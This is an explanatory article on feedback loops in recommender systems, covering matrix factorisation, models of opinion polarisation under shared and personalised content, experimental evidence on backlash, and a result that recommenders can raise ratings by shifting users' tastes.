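# Feedback loops in recommender systems: how recommended content shifts user preferences over time

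## How a recommender learns from the tastes it may be changing

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a large stock of videos, posts, songs or products. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to social media feeds, search engines, streaming services, online shops and games. Most of these systems work from a record of past behaviour, such as what a person clicked, rated or watched to the end. But the system itself chose much of what that person had the chance to click, so its recommendations shape the behaviour that becomes the data for later recommendations. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

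If people also come to like what they see, the recommender is changing the tastes it is trying to estimate. Researchers have studied this problem in two ways. Some write down a rule for how tastes change and work out its consequences with mathematics or simulation. Others change what real people see and measure the effects. In public debate, the subject is mostly called the "filter bubble", a term with so many competing definitions that Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, proposed dropping it and studying the feedback loop instead.

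### Once round the loop

Ana, an imagined user, opens a video app. The app narrows its catalogue to candidate items, the videos that might interest her, and predicts her engagement with each one. Engagement means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. The app then ranks the candidates by predicted engagement and shows her the top ones.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes engagement prediction as the core of almost every social media feed. A company may care about advertising revenue or customer satisfaction, but it uses engagement because only engagement gives it feedback on every item. Companies choose what counts as engagement. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It now ranks them by expected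 watch time, so a video Ana skips counts as zero minutes and one she leaves after a minute counts as one.

Ana watches one woodworking video to the end, gives up on another and scrolls past the rest. The app adds these reactions to its data, retrains its model on all of it, and uses the retrained model for tomorrow's predictions. It gets no reaction to videos it didn't show her, so it learns nothing directly about whether she would have enjoyed them.

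Stray and colleagues reduce the loop to three variables: what the system shows, what the user engages with and what the user thinks. A recommender's designers control only the link from engagement to what appears next. The other two links (from what people see to what they think, and from what they think to what they engage with) depend on psychology and on everything else in people's lives. After reviewing the evidence in 2023, Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists in some form, often weakly and only in some contexts. They knew of no study that had measured the whole loop in real users of a recommender.

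### Tastes as lists of numbers

A recommender has to turn tastes into numbers before it can calculate with them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) uses the standard form, in which a preference vector represents a user's tastes with one number for each attribute of the content. Each item has a vector of the same length, which records how strongly the item has each attribute. Affinity, meaning how much the user likes the item, is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the two numbers for each attribute and adding up the results.

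Suppose there are only two attributes, one running from serious (−1) to comic (+1) and the other from fictional (−1) to factual (+1). Ana's vector is (0.6, 0.8), so she leans towards comedy and more strongly towards fact.

- A funny science explainer at (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.
- A sitcom clip at (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, because she likes the jokes and dislikes the invention in equal measure.
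- A tragic drama at (−0.8, −0.6) gives −0.96.

Nobody hands a real system these vectors. The classic way to obtain them is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out during the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings. Picture a grid with a row for every customer and a column for every film. Netflix released more than 100 million ratings from about 500,000 customers on some 17,000 films, which fills little more than 1% of the cells. Matrix factorisation looks for one vector p per user and one vector q per film whose inner products come as close as possible to the known ratings r. It minimises the sum, over all known ratings, of

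(r − p·q)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²).

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorise the few ratings it has, and λ sets how heavy that penalty is.

One common fitting method goes through the ratings one at a time. Suppose the system's current estimate of Ana is (0.6, 0.8), and it predicts a rating of 0 for the sitcom clip, but she gives it 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The method adds a small multiple of the error times the clip's vector to Ana's vector, and the same multiple of the error times Ana's vector to the clip's. With a multiplier of 0.1 and the penalty left out, the estimate of Ana moves to (0.64, 0.77). After enough passes over enough ratings, similar items end up with similar vectors without anyone labelling them. In the Netflix data, the main axis that Koren and colleagues found ran from lowbrow comedies and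 horror to serious drama with strong female leads.

When users don't rate items, the system guesses their preferences from their behaviour. Each guess, "probably likes" or "probably not interested", is cruder than a rating, and the system can weight it by how long or how often the person watched.

Engineers call a vector learned in this way an embedding. It is the system's estimate of the user's tastes, and it may be wrong. The basic method also assumes that those tastes are fixed, so it treats a rating from three years ago and one from yesterday as measurements of the same tastes. Koren and colleagues knew that tastes change (a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later), and they gave a version in which the user's vector varies with time, which predicted ratings better. However, that version treats the change as a function of the date and has no term for what the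 system recommended in the meantime.

A newer model, described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), a study of viewing on Netflix, doesn't store a separate vector for each user. It computes the vector from the titles the person has watched so far, using learned weights for how much each title counts. Ana's vector would therefore change after every film she watches. It is still hard to tell whether one film led her to the next or a steady taste explains both. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge this problem but focus on tracking the changes rather than separating the two causes.

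### Discovery or change

Four things can change as the feedback loop runs: exposure (what the app shows), consumption (what Ana watches), the system's estimate of her, and her tastes. The first three leave traces in the company's records, but her tastes do not. Writers often infer her tastes from what she watches, which Stray and colleagues criticise as confusing behaviour with preference.

Suppose that in January the app shows Ana ten woodworking videos and she opens two. In March it shows her thirty and she opens eighteen. Exposure has tripled, consumption has risen ninefold, and her embedding has moved towards woodworking. At least two different histories could leave exactly this log. In one, Ana has loved hand-cut joinery for years and is bored by reviews of power tools. The January videos were mostly reviews, and by March the app had learned to show her joinery. This is preference discovery,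 in which the system learns of a taste the user already had. In the other history, Ana cared for neither kind in January, opened two joinery videos out of idleness, and grew fond of the craft as more of them arrived, so her taste itself changed.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, suggest that Ana's tastes may have been fixed all along without her knowing what they were. In their model, a consumer's true tastes are a constant vector. She has only an estimate of it, which she revises by regression on everything she has consumed. If two things always come together, say joinery and a charming presenter, she cannot tell which she enjoyed. Her choices shift as her estimate does, so from outside her tastes appear to be changing. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require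 knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention another possibility, that the system has taught people to behave in ways that raise its score. They also complain that "preference" in this literature can cover beliefs and moods as well as likes.

If two models imply the same distribution of interactions, no amount of interaction data can show which is correct. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to separate a user's stable preferences from those that depend on context. Separating them there requires restrictions on the model and enough variation in the features, in addition to a good fit to the data.

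Another option is to ask people. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran a six-month field experiment with over 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. They took the 750 films that the site rated most suitable for each user and split them at random into three groups. The site recommended films from one group, asked for the user's opinion of films in another to bring them to mind without endorsing them, and left the third alone. Users went on to watch 1.2% of the films in the untouched group. Asking about a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the share by 1.8. Surveys before and after showed that when users had been unsure about a film, the recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction, which partly explains the effect. So Ana might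 click more because she now expects to enjoy a video, even though what she enjoys hasn't changed, and a click log could not reveal that.

### Which part of the system each loop alters

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the loops by the component that a decision acts on. The table applies this scheme to Ana.

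| Loop | What the recommendation alters | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the platform | Poor picks drive her away, and the data lose people like her |
| Individual | The user's tastes | She grows fond of woodworking |
| Feature | The measurements that stand for the user | Her recorded woodworking hours rise because the app offered more of it |
| Machine-learning model | The data for retraining | The app gets her reactions only to what it showed |
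| Outcome | The response itself | She clicks a video because it is at the top, and likes it no more than before |

Only the individual loop changes users' preferences. Several loops can run at once, and their effects can conflict. Pagan and colleagues found this when they simulated each loop alone, using 1,000 users in two groups and a single video, which the system recommended to a user whenever it predicted that user's interest to be above 0.5. In the feature loop, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and the fresh data from each round corrected the mistake. In the individual loop, users' interest split towards the two extremes. That result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that a recommendation raises interest and the lack of one lowers it.

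The outcome loop is hard to recognize from click data. In this loop, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and its absence lowered the chance by 20%, but nobody's interests changed. The system's predictions still drifted until they were about 0.2 too high for the more interested group and 0.2 too low for the other. An analyst with only the clicks would see the two groups moving apart, much as in the individual loop.

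### From one broadcast to a ranked feed

How much the loop can affect one person depends on how closely the content follows that person's record. At one end is non-personalised exposure, where content is chosen without regard to the individual's tastes. A newspaper's front page, for example, shows every reader the same stories. Even that may divide an audience if people show biased assimilation, the tendency to move towards content they already agree with and away from content they disagree with. Random selection gives each person different content, but the differences are unrelated to taste. A popularity list is the same for everyone. It contains a loop, because everyone's clicks yesterday decide today's list, but Ana's own clicks hardly affect it. It may also be a poor way for her to find out what she likes. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, people learn their tastes more slowly from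 bundles that lean towards items already popular and often consumed together, and faster from unfamiliar combinations.

A chronological feed of followed accounts is harder to classify. Twitter's feed before 2016 was close to a pure example, showing posts from the accounts a user followed and posts those accounts retweeted. No algorithm estimated users' tastes, but their tastes still shaped the feed through their choice of whom to follow. An experiment that moves people from a ranked feed to a chronological one therefore removes the ranking but keeps much of the tailoring.

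The far end of the range is fully personalised exposure, where a system chooses content for each user from an estimate of that user's tastes. TikTok's "For You" page comes close, because the accounts a user follows have little effect on what it shows. Many feeds are a mixture in which the user chooses the accounts and an algorithm chooses the order. The order alone can greatly affect what users see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

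Zielnicki and colleagues estimated part of this range. They fitted a model of daily choices to about two million American Netflix users and some 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, the appeal of a title is the inner product of the user's vector and the title's, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. They then simulated how other recommenders would affect engagement, defined as the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16%, a popularity list by 12%, and plain matrix factorisation, the state of the art a decade earlier, by 4%.

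These are model estimates, and most of the team worked at Netflix. But the team checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment that promoted some categories of title and demoted others, with about a million users in each of eight arms. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with their actual choices. The 16% is also a share of all viewing, including viewing that no change of recommender would remove, such as titles people searched for or were already halfway through.

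The study also breaks down why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. Showing a typical recommended title to an average user roughly triples that user's very small chance of watching it. The users Netflix picks for that title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who does not get the recommendation. The effect of exposure on an average user accounts for only 6.8% of that gap. Another 41.9% arises because the chosen users respond more strongly to the recommendation, though this figure depends on the model's assumption that the recommendation bonus is the same for everyone. The remaining 51.3% arises because those users were already more inclined to watch the title.

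## The same content for everyone: how one audience splits in two

Non-personalised exposure, where everyone sees the same content, is the easiest case to analyse because it doesn't require a model of the recommender. A psychology experiment from the 1970s suggested that shared content can widen the differences between people.

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested 48 undergraduates with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the students saw the result first, then the method and what critics said about it. They rated the studies and reported how far their views had moved, on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study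 1.5 on average and the anti-deterrence study −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters ended up reporting that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

The original tables, which Guess and Coppock (2018) reprint in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, show that when the students had seen only a study's result, both camps moved in the direction of that result. The pro-deterrence result shifted supporters by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4, both towards capital punishment. Only after reading the details and criticisms did opponents report that this study had pushed them the other way, by 0.9. So people discount unwelcome content, and they may also move away from it. The models below differ on the second effect.

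### A threshold between two extremes

Classic models of opinion cannot produce a split like this. In the best-known model, which Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their friends' opinions. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) proved that such averaging never increases the total disagreement between friends, however strongly people prefer friends who resemble them. They therefore added biased assimilation to the model.

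Let x, between 0 and 1, be a person's support for some position, and let s be the share of support for it in the surrounding content, which is the same for everyone and does not change. The person gives weight w to their present opinion. The next opinion is

x(t+1) = [w·x + xᵇ·s] / [w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s)],

where every x on the right is the present opinion x(t). Favourable content gets the extra weight xᵇ and unfavourable content gets (1 − x)ᵇ, so the bias parameter b sets how much a person's existing view colours what they take in. With b = 0 both extra weights equal 1, and the formula is plain averaging.

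A little algebra shows when an opinion rises. It does so exactly when

[x/(1 − x)]ᵇ⁻¹ > (1 − s)/s.

The two sides are equal at one value of x, which Dandekar and colleagues call the polarisation threshold. If b is above 1, the left side grows with x, so a person slightly above the threshold moves up, which makes the left side larger still, and they continue towards 1. A person slightly below the threshold moves down to 0. Someone exactly at the threshold stays there, but it is unstable because any nudge moves them away from it. If b is below 1, the exponent is negative and the left side shrinks as x grows, so people on both sides move towards the threshold and end up agreeing.

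With b = 2, w = 1 and content that is 60% favourable, the threshold is 0.4. Ana, at 0.45, moves up to 0.46 at the first step. Ben, another imagined user, starts at 0.35 and moves down to 0.34, although most of what he sees is favourable. After enough steps, they end up at opposite extremes.

The split needs mixed content, from which each person keeps mainly the part that supports their existing opinion. Content in this model never pushes anyone towards the opposite view, so if all of it were favourable (s = 1), Ben's opinion would rise too. When Dandekar and colleagues let people influence one another in a simple network of like-minded groups, b of 1 or more again produced polarisation, while smaller values led to consensus or to lasting disagreement that did not grow.

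### One message, shown again and again

Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, treat many topics at once. They had political campaigns and advertising in mind, but the mathematics is the same for tastes and content. A person is a vector u of length 1, like the preference vectors already described, and a message is a vector v of length 1. When the person sees the message, the model computes

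w = u + η(u·v)v

and then rescales w to length 1. The number η is the step size, and u·v is the person's affinity for the message. This is an affinity-driven update, since the change is proportional to the affinity. A person who likes the message moves towards it. For a person who dislikes it, u·v is negative, so the added piece points away from v. (Dean and Morgenstern use the same rule for recommendations chosen user by user.)

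The effect of repetition comes out neatly in terms of the angle θ between person and message. Split u into a part along v, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to v, of length sin θ. The update adds η cos θ to the first part and leaves the second alone, so the two parts become (1 + η)cos θ and sin θ. The tangent of an angle is the second divided by the first, and rescaling shrinks both in the same proportion. Hence

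tan θ(new) = tan θ / (1 + η),

and after n showings the tangent is the original one divided by (1 + η)ⁿ. If θ starts below 90°, it falls towards 0° and the person ends up aligned with the message. If θ starts above 90°, the tangent is negative, and shrinking it takes the angle to 180°, directly opposite the message. A person at exactly 90° has no affinity for the message and never moves. Like the threshold in Dandekar and colleagues' model, that position is unstable.

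Suppose η = 0.5, with Ana at 80° from the message and Ben at 100° on the same arc, 20° apart. Neither cares much about the message: Ana's affinity is 0.17 and Ben's is −0.17. The first showing moves each of them by less than 5°. After five showings, the tangent of each angle has shrunk in magnitude by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Ana is now at about 37° and Ben at about 143°, roughly 106° apart, with affinities of 0.80 and −0.80. After ten showings, each is within 6° of a pole. Both saw the same content throughout, and they split because of a small difference in their first reactions.

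A message can also link previously unrelated topics. In one simulation by Hązła and colleagues, 500 people held varied opinions on three topics and none on a new product. An advertiser's message combined the product with the first topic, and everyone saw it five times, with η = 1. People who leaned towards the advertiser's side of that topic came to like the product, the others came to dislike it, and the audience grew more divided on the topic too. The researchers give the example of an electric car advertisement that appeals to liberal values. It wins over some buyers and antagonises others, and car preferences begin to align with politics, which the advertiser may not have intended.

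### Random messages and rival advertisers

Repeating a single message is an extreme case, but varied messages also split the audience in this model. Hązła and colleagues proved that if everyone sees the same sequence of messages, each drawn uniformly at random from all directions, then the angle between any two people's opinions tends to 0° or 180° with probability 1. The population therefore gathers into two opposite clusters. The clusters never settle, because each new message moves them, but they stay opposite. If the starting opinions are spread symmetrically, the clusters are roughly equal in size.

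The proof uses two facts. First, a random message leaves the angle between two people unchanged on average. Second, while the angle is not close to 0° or 180°, there is always a fair chance that it will move noticeably towards the nearer end, so it can settle only at 0° or 180°. Since the average stays at the starting angle, the chance of ending at 180° is the starting angle divided by 180°. If Ana and Ben start 20° apart, they have a 20/180 chance, or one in nine, of finishing as opposites, and otherwise they finish together.

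In this model, the audience polarises only if everyone receives the same random sequence. If Ana and Ben each received a separate random stream, their tastes would wander independently and no clusters would form.

Two competing advertisers do no better than one at keeping opinions spread out. Suppose that at each step everyone sees the same message, chosen at random from two fixed messages. If the angle between the messages is less than 90°, each person's opinion ends up either in the wedge between them or in the opposite wedge. If the messages are close enough (within about 51° of each other when η = 0.5), the opinions in each wedge also converge on one another, and the audience again forms two opposite points.

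An advertiser with a goal and unlimited messages faces a different problem, namely how to bring as many people as possible round to a target opinion. Showing the target message over and over is generally not the best method, since it drives away everyone who starts on the wrong side. The best strategy has two stages:

- Find the hemisphere (half of the sphere of possible opinions) that contains the most people, and repeat a message from its centre until they have gathered there.
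- Lead the whole group towards the target in small steps, using messages it already likes.

The number of people an advertiser can win over this way depends only on how many have opinions that fit in one hemisphere, not on the target. Two people with exactly opposite opinions stay opposite whatever they see, so the advertiser can't win over both.

Finding that hemisphere is computationally hard when there are many topics. Even if some hemisphere holds 99% of the population, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one that holds more than 51%, unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of seemingly intractable problems is easy. This limit applies to the worst case. An exact search is feasible with few topics, and efficient methods exist when the crowded hemisphere has few people near its edge. For a large population spread evenly over the sphere, searching gains little, because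 the best strategy wins about half the people and so does repeating a randomly chosen message.

Hązła and colleagues also consider an advertiser who can send only one message, where polarisation becomes a side effect that harms others. If two people already disagree, with opinions whose inner product is −0.5, and η = 1, a message designed to raise both people's interest in a new product as evenly as possible increases the inner product to −0.13. A message designed to win over one of them as strongly as possible lowers it to −0.63. If people buy only when they are strongly enthusiastic, only the second message sells anything, and a seller who doesn't care about division will choose it.

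### How general is the split?

The original proofs covered particular cases, and it was unclear how much they depended on symmetry. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, showed that the split still occurs under several changes to the model. In one variant, people move a fixed amount towards or away from a message, however mild their reaction. In another, called the party model, a random issue divides people into two sides, and each person moves towards those on the same side and away from the rest. Both variants polarise with any number of topics, even if the messages or issues are not uniformly distributed, as long as every direction remains reasonably likely. The party model also requires that everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries.

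They also found a case in which the audience never settles. Suppose that every message is about a single topic, and chance picks the topic. Ana keeps her earlier vector, (0.6, 0.8), and Ben's is (0.6, −0.8), so both like comedy but only Ana likes factual content. Whenever comedy has had more showings by a good margin, both of them stand close to pure comedy and agree. Whenever factual content is well ahead, they stand at opposite poles. In a random sequence the lead changes hands again and again, for ever, so Ana and Ben keep switching between agreement and opposition. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarisation. At any given late moment the audience is very probably close to polarised, but it never stays so for good. (Their definition of a polarised audience includes one in which everybody agrees, though from varied starting points with many people that outcome is very unlikely.)

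The rule also splits people when they hear from one another, with no broadcaster. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, 2025) proves this for a population in which a randomly chosen person repeatedly updates on another's opinion. The only exceptions are populations that start out divided into groups with no positive or negative affinity for each other. The proof doesn't cover people who can influence each other only through social network ties. No one yet knows how large the two camps would be if liked opinions attracted more strongly than disliked ones repelled.

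### What the rule takes for granted

In the geometric model, a message and its exact opposite have the same effect, because replacing v with −v in η(u·v)v introduces two minus signs that cancel. A campaign for a policy and an equally broad campaign against it would therefore divide the public in the same way. Hązła and colleagues admit that this may look cynical. They point out that the result holds only if the second message reverses the first on every topic, and they cite field evidence that opposing views can harden opinions.

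As a result, nobody in the model can win an opponent over directly. The paper's answer is that real persuasion often works through something already agreed ("x is good, since it is quite like y"), which the model allows. That seems a fair description of some persuasion, but whether it describes all persuasion is an empirical question.

The fixed length of u represents a limited budget of attention, so a person who comes to care more about one topic must care less about others. This assumption doesn't affect the angles in the example, because each vector would point in the same direction at every step with or without rescaling. Rescaling does stop affinities from growing without limit. It also prevents users from becoming lukewarm about everything, as bored users presumably do. Hązła and colleagues tried other ways of measuring length and saw similar behaviour in their simulations. They left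 out new arrivals in the population and all influences other than the messages.

Repulsion matters much more. The table repeats the example of Ana at 80° and Ben at 100°, with η = 0.5, under three assumptions about the effect of a disliked message. In the last row, the message pulls on everyone equally because the update adds ηv regardless of affinity.

| Effect of a message on someone who dislikes it | Ana after five showings | Ben after five showings | Gap (20° at the start) |
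|---|---|---|---|
| It repels | 37° | 143° | 106° |
| It does nothing | 37° | 100° | 63° |
| It attracts, as it does everyone else | 11° | 15° | 4° |

If disliked content has no effect on people, the audience still splits into those who are won over and those who stay where they were, but nobody moves to the opposite pole. If it persuades them a little, showing everyone the same content produces agreement. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), lists distancing from others' opinions and biased assimilation as separate routes to polarisation. The affinity-driven update includes both, so evidence that people discount unwelcome content is not enough to support it.

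### Does disliked content repel?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed Democrats and Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week. They then offered a randomly chosen group money to follow, for a month, an automated account that shared messages from politicians, media and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike the 1979 experiment, this one had a randomised comparison group and took place on a real platform. It is good evidence that repulsion can happen, at least in one party and with messages from partisan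 figures.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from outlets on the opposing side reduced affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party. The two results are compatible, since people can dislike their opponents less without changing their views on policy, and news outlets may provoke people less than politicians do. But the Facebook result shows that opposing content does not always drive people further from the other side.

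Guess and Coppock tested for repulsion, which they call backlash, in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They defined it as a change of attitude against the information received, and compared people randomly assigned different information. They found no convincing sign of it. In the minimum wage experiment, participants watched videos for or against an increase and then named the wage they wanted. Among people who started with extreme positions, where backlash should be most likely, the favourable videos raised that wage by about $0.96 and the unfavourable ones lowered it by about $0.99. When Guess and Coppock split the participants into many subgroups, several estimates pointed towards backlash, but nearly all were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was that evidence against gun control slightly raised support for it, on one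 measure, among people who considered the issue unimportant. That result passed only a lenient test of significance (the 10% level) and did not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a minority who do recoil, so their experiments show that backlash is uncommon but do not rule it out.

Guess and Coppock's capital punishment experiment also helps explain the 1979 result. In an exact replication of that study, 118 people read one study on each side and then reported how their views had changed. As in 1979, supporters reported moving towards the death penalty (by 2.6 points) and opponents away from it (by 3.1). But Lord and colleagues had no group that read different evidence or none, and they relied on people's own accounts of how they had changed. When Guess and Coppock compared people assigned different mixes of evidence, each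 pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence and each contrary study lowered it, among both supporters and opponents. According to their appendix, no replication that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people to describe the change, has found polarisation. Consistent with this, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in the changes that people reported on capital punishment, generally stronger among those with extreme views.

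Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some individuals do become more extreme after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguished this from a change that looks similar in the data, in which someone with no opinion forms a moderate one. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even unbiased readers can diverge after seeing the same mixed evidence.

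Mixed evidence may be a poor test of stubbornness, because two contradictory studies give people little reason to change their minds. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin gave people strong evidence pointing one way on capital punishment, gun control and whether video games cause aggression. People shifted towards the evidence even when it opposed their views, and in many cases the shift lasted until the next day, according to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025). Strongly slanted news seldom backfires either, according to *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*.

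This evidence suggests that repulsion happens only occasionally, so a model that applies it at full strength to every disliked item will overstate how far a shared broadcast drives people apart. This objection applies less to Dandekar and colleagues' model, which assumes only that people discount what they disagree with. But that model predicts that strongly biased people will move apart on mixed content, and the before-and-after measurements have not found that as a general pattern. All these experiments also concern political arguments, where a person can weigh a claim and concede a point. None of them tested whether disliking a song or a cookery video makes someone dislike the next one more.

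## Personalised content: how each user converges on the nearest item

Dean and Morgenstern kept both halves of the affinity-driven update and changed only the choice of items, which the system now picks for each user separately. A personalised feed mostly shows people things they already like, so the weaker half of the update, in which disliked content pushes people away, matters less here than it did for a shared broadcast.

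The recommender has a fixed catalogue and access to every item's vector. At each step it shows the user one item, q, and measures the user's affinity for it, with or without random error. The affinity-driven update then changes the user's preference vector, p. Users do not affect one another, so the analysis can consider a single user.

### Repeating one item until the user matches it

Suppose the app picks one item for Ana and keeps showing it. She is then in the same position as someone who hears one message over and over: each showing divides the tangent of her angle to the item by 1 + η, so she converges on the item, or on its exact opposite if she starts more than 90° away. Dean and Morgenstern write this in terms of affinity:

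1/(pₜ·q)² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ × [1/(p₀·q)² − 1],

where t counts the showings. Affinity is the cosine of the angle, and 1/cos² − 1 equals tan², so the formula is the tangent rule squared.

A constant η means that the thousandth video moves Ana as readily as the first. Dean and Morgenstern also consider a step size that shrinks as η/(t + s), where s is a fixed whole number, to represent people who become less sensitive to recommendations over time. Ana still converges on the item, but more slowly. With η = 1 and s = 1, the steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and n showings divide the tangent by n + 1. If she starts 80° from the item, she is 43° away after five showings, 27° after ten and 3° after a hundred. With a constant step of 0.5, she would be within 6° after ten.

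This convergence depends on how fast the steps shrink. If they were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which is outside the two settings in the paper, the tangent of the angle would shrink by a factor of at most about 3.7, however many times the app showed the item. Ana would stop about 57° from the item. People whose tastes harden quickly enough would therefore keep much of their original preferences.

### Why almost any item will do

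In the first half of the paper, the recommender's goal is to maximise total affinity. Affinity is at most 1 at each step, so regret is the sum of the shortfalls, 1 − p·q, over all T recommendations. Regret stays below a fixed limit here, whereas in most problems of this kind it keeps growing with T because the system keeps making mistakes.

The reason takes two steps. At an angle θ below 90°, the shortfall is 1 − cos θ, which is never more than tan²θ. Each showing divides tan²θ by (1 + η)², so the shortfalls add up to no more than a geometric series:

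R(T) ≤ tan²θ₀ × (1 + η)²/(η² + 2η), for every T,

where θ₀ is the starting angle. With η = 0.5, the fraction equals 1.8. With the shrinking steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, the corresponding number is π²/6, or about 1.64. (The paper's formal statements misprint the exponent in the earlier formula and the fraction in this one. Its proofs give the versions used here.)

Two hypothetical apps each show Ana a single item 1,000 times, with η = 0.5. The first uses detailed data about her to choose an item 10° from her tastes, and its total regret, the sum of the shortfalls, is 0.03. The second lacks that data and shows her an item 80° away, to which she is almost indifferent. Its total regret is 3.4, mostly from a few lukewarm reactions at the start. Averaged over 1,000 showings, the difference is tiny, with affinities of 0.99997 and 0.997. But Ana's tastes move 10° with the first app and 80° with the second.

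Dean and Morgenstern therefore call the goal of maximising affinity almost trivial. The system needs to find an item less than 90° from the user and keep showing it. If the item is more than 90° away, the user's affinity for it falls towards −1, and the system loses nearly 2 at every step compared with showing an item on the user's side.

### Finding the right side from noisy ratings

A new user's side is unknown, so the system has to test for it. Dean and Morgenstern use an explore-then-commit algorithm, which experiments for a set period and then sticks to one choice. In a poster on the paper, Dean and Morgenstern describe the simplest version, for a catalogue that contains some item and its exact opposite:

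1. Show one of the two for a fixed number of steps and add up the ratings.
2. If the total is negative, switch to the opposite item for good. Otherwise, keep showing the first.

Each rating is the user's true affinity plus a random error, whose size is given by σ. For a run of T recommendations, the test lasts σ² log(T)/a² steps, where a is the strength of the user's first reaction, positive or negative. If σ and a are both 0.5, a run of 1,000 recommendations needs seven test showings, and a run of a million needs fourteen. With a test of this length, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 1 in T. A wrong result adds at most 2 to the regret at each of T steps, so such errors add at most about 2 to the expected regret, however long the run. The total expected regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

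Unusually, this test changes the tastes it measures, and in this model the change helps the app. Repetition makes Ana's reactions to a liked item warmer and her reactions to a disliked one colder, so the signal gets clearer either way. An item and its opposite also move her in exactly the same direction, so testing the one she dislikes pushes her towards its opposite, which the app will show her next.

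Dean and Morgenstern's version works with any two items more than 90° apart, if the user likes one and dislikes the other. They prove that testing the disliked item cannot make the user dislike the liked one. But the designer needs such a pair, and only exact opposites work for every possible user.

This argument depends partly on repulsion. If people instead slowly came to like items they had disliked, the signal from a disliked item would fade during the test. But the task would become easier overall, because there would no longer be a wrong side.

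Regret this low is not typical of systems that alter what they measure. Two other papers study a recommender-like problem in which each action also changes a hidden state, by a rule the system doesn't know. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) achieves regret that grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduce this to roughly the square root of T. Ignoring constant factors, those rates give regret of 10,000 and 1,000 over a million steps, compared with about 14 for logarithmic growth. The comparison is only rough, because both papers measure regret against the best action sequence planned in advance. Still, the gap suggests that Dean and Morgenstern's result depends heavily on a rule that makes every liked item more liked.

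### What a high rating proves

The explore-then-commit algorithm learns only which half of the space contains Ana's tastes. If the content had fifty attributes, the algorithm would not have estimated any of her fifty numbers. Yet her ratings end up almost perfect. By then the item's vector describes her tastes accurately, so an engineer who checked predictions against her behaviour would find an excellent fit.

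In this model, high ratings and accurate predictions do not show that a system has learned what the user originally liked, because the user may simply have come to like what the system recommended. According to Dean and Morgenstern, the dynamics reward policies that "learn very little about user preferences" and change those preferences instead. Judged by improvement in ratings, the worse-informed of the two apps above would even look better, since its ratings rise from 0.17 to nearly 1, while the careful app's ratings start at 0.98 and can barely rise.

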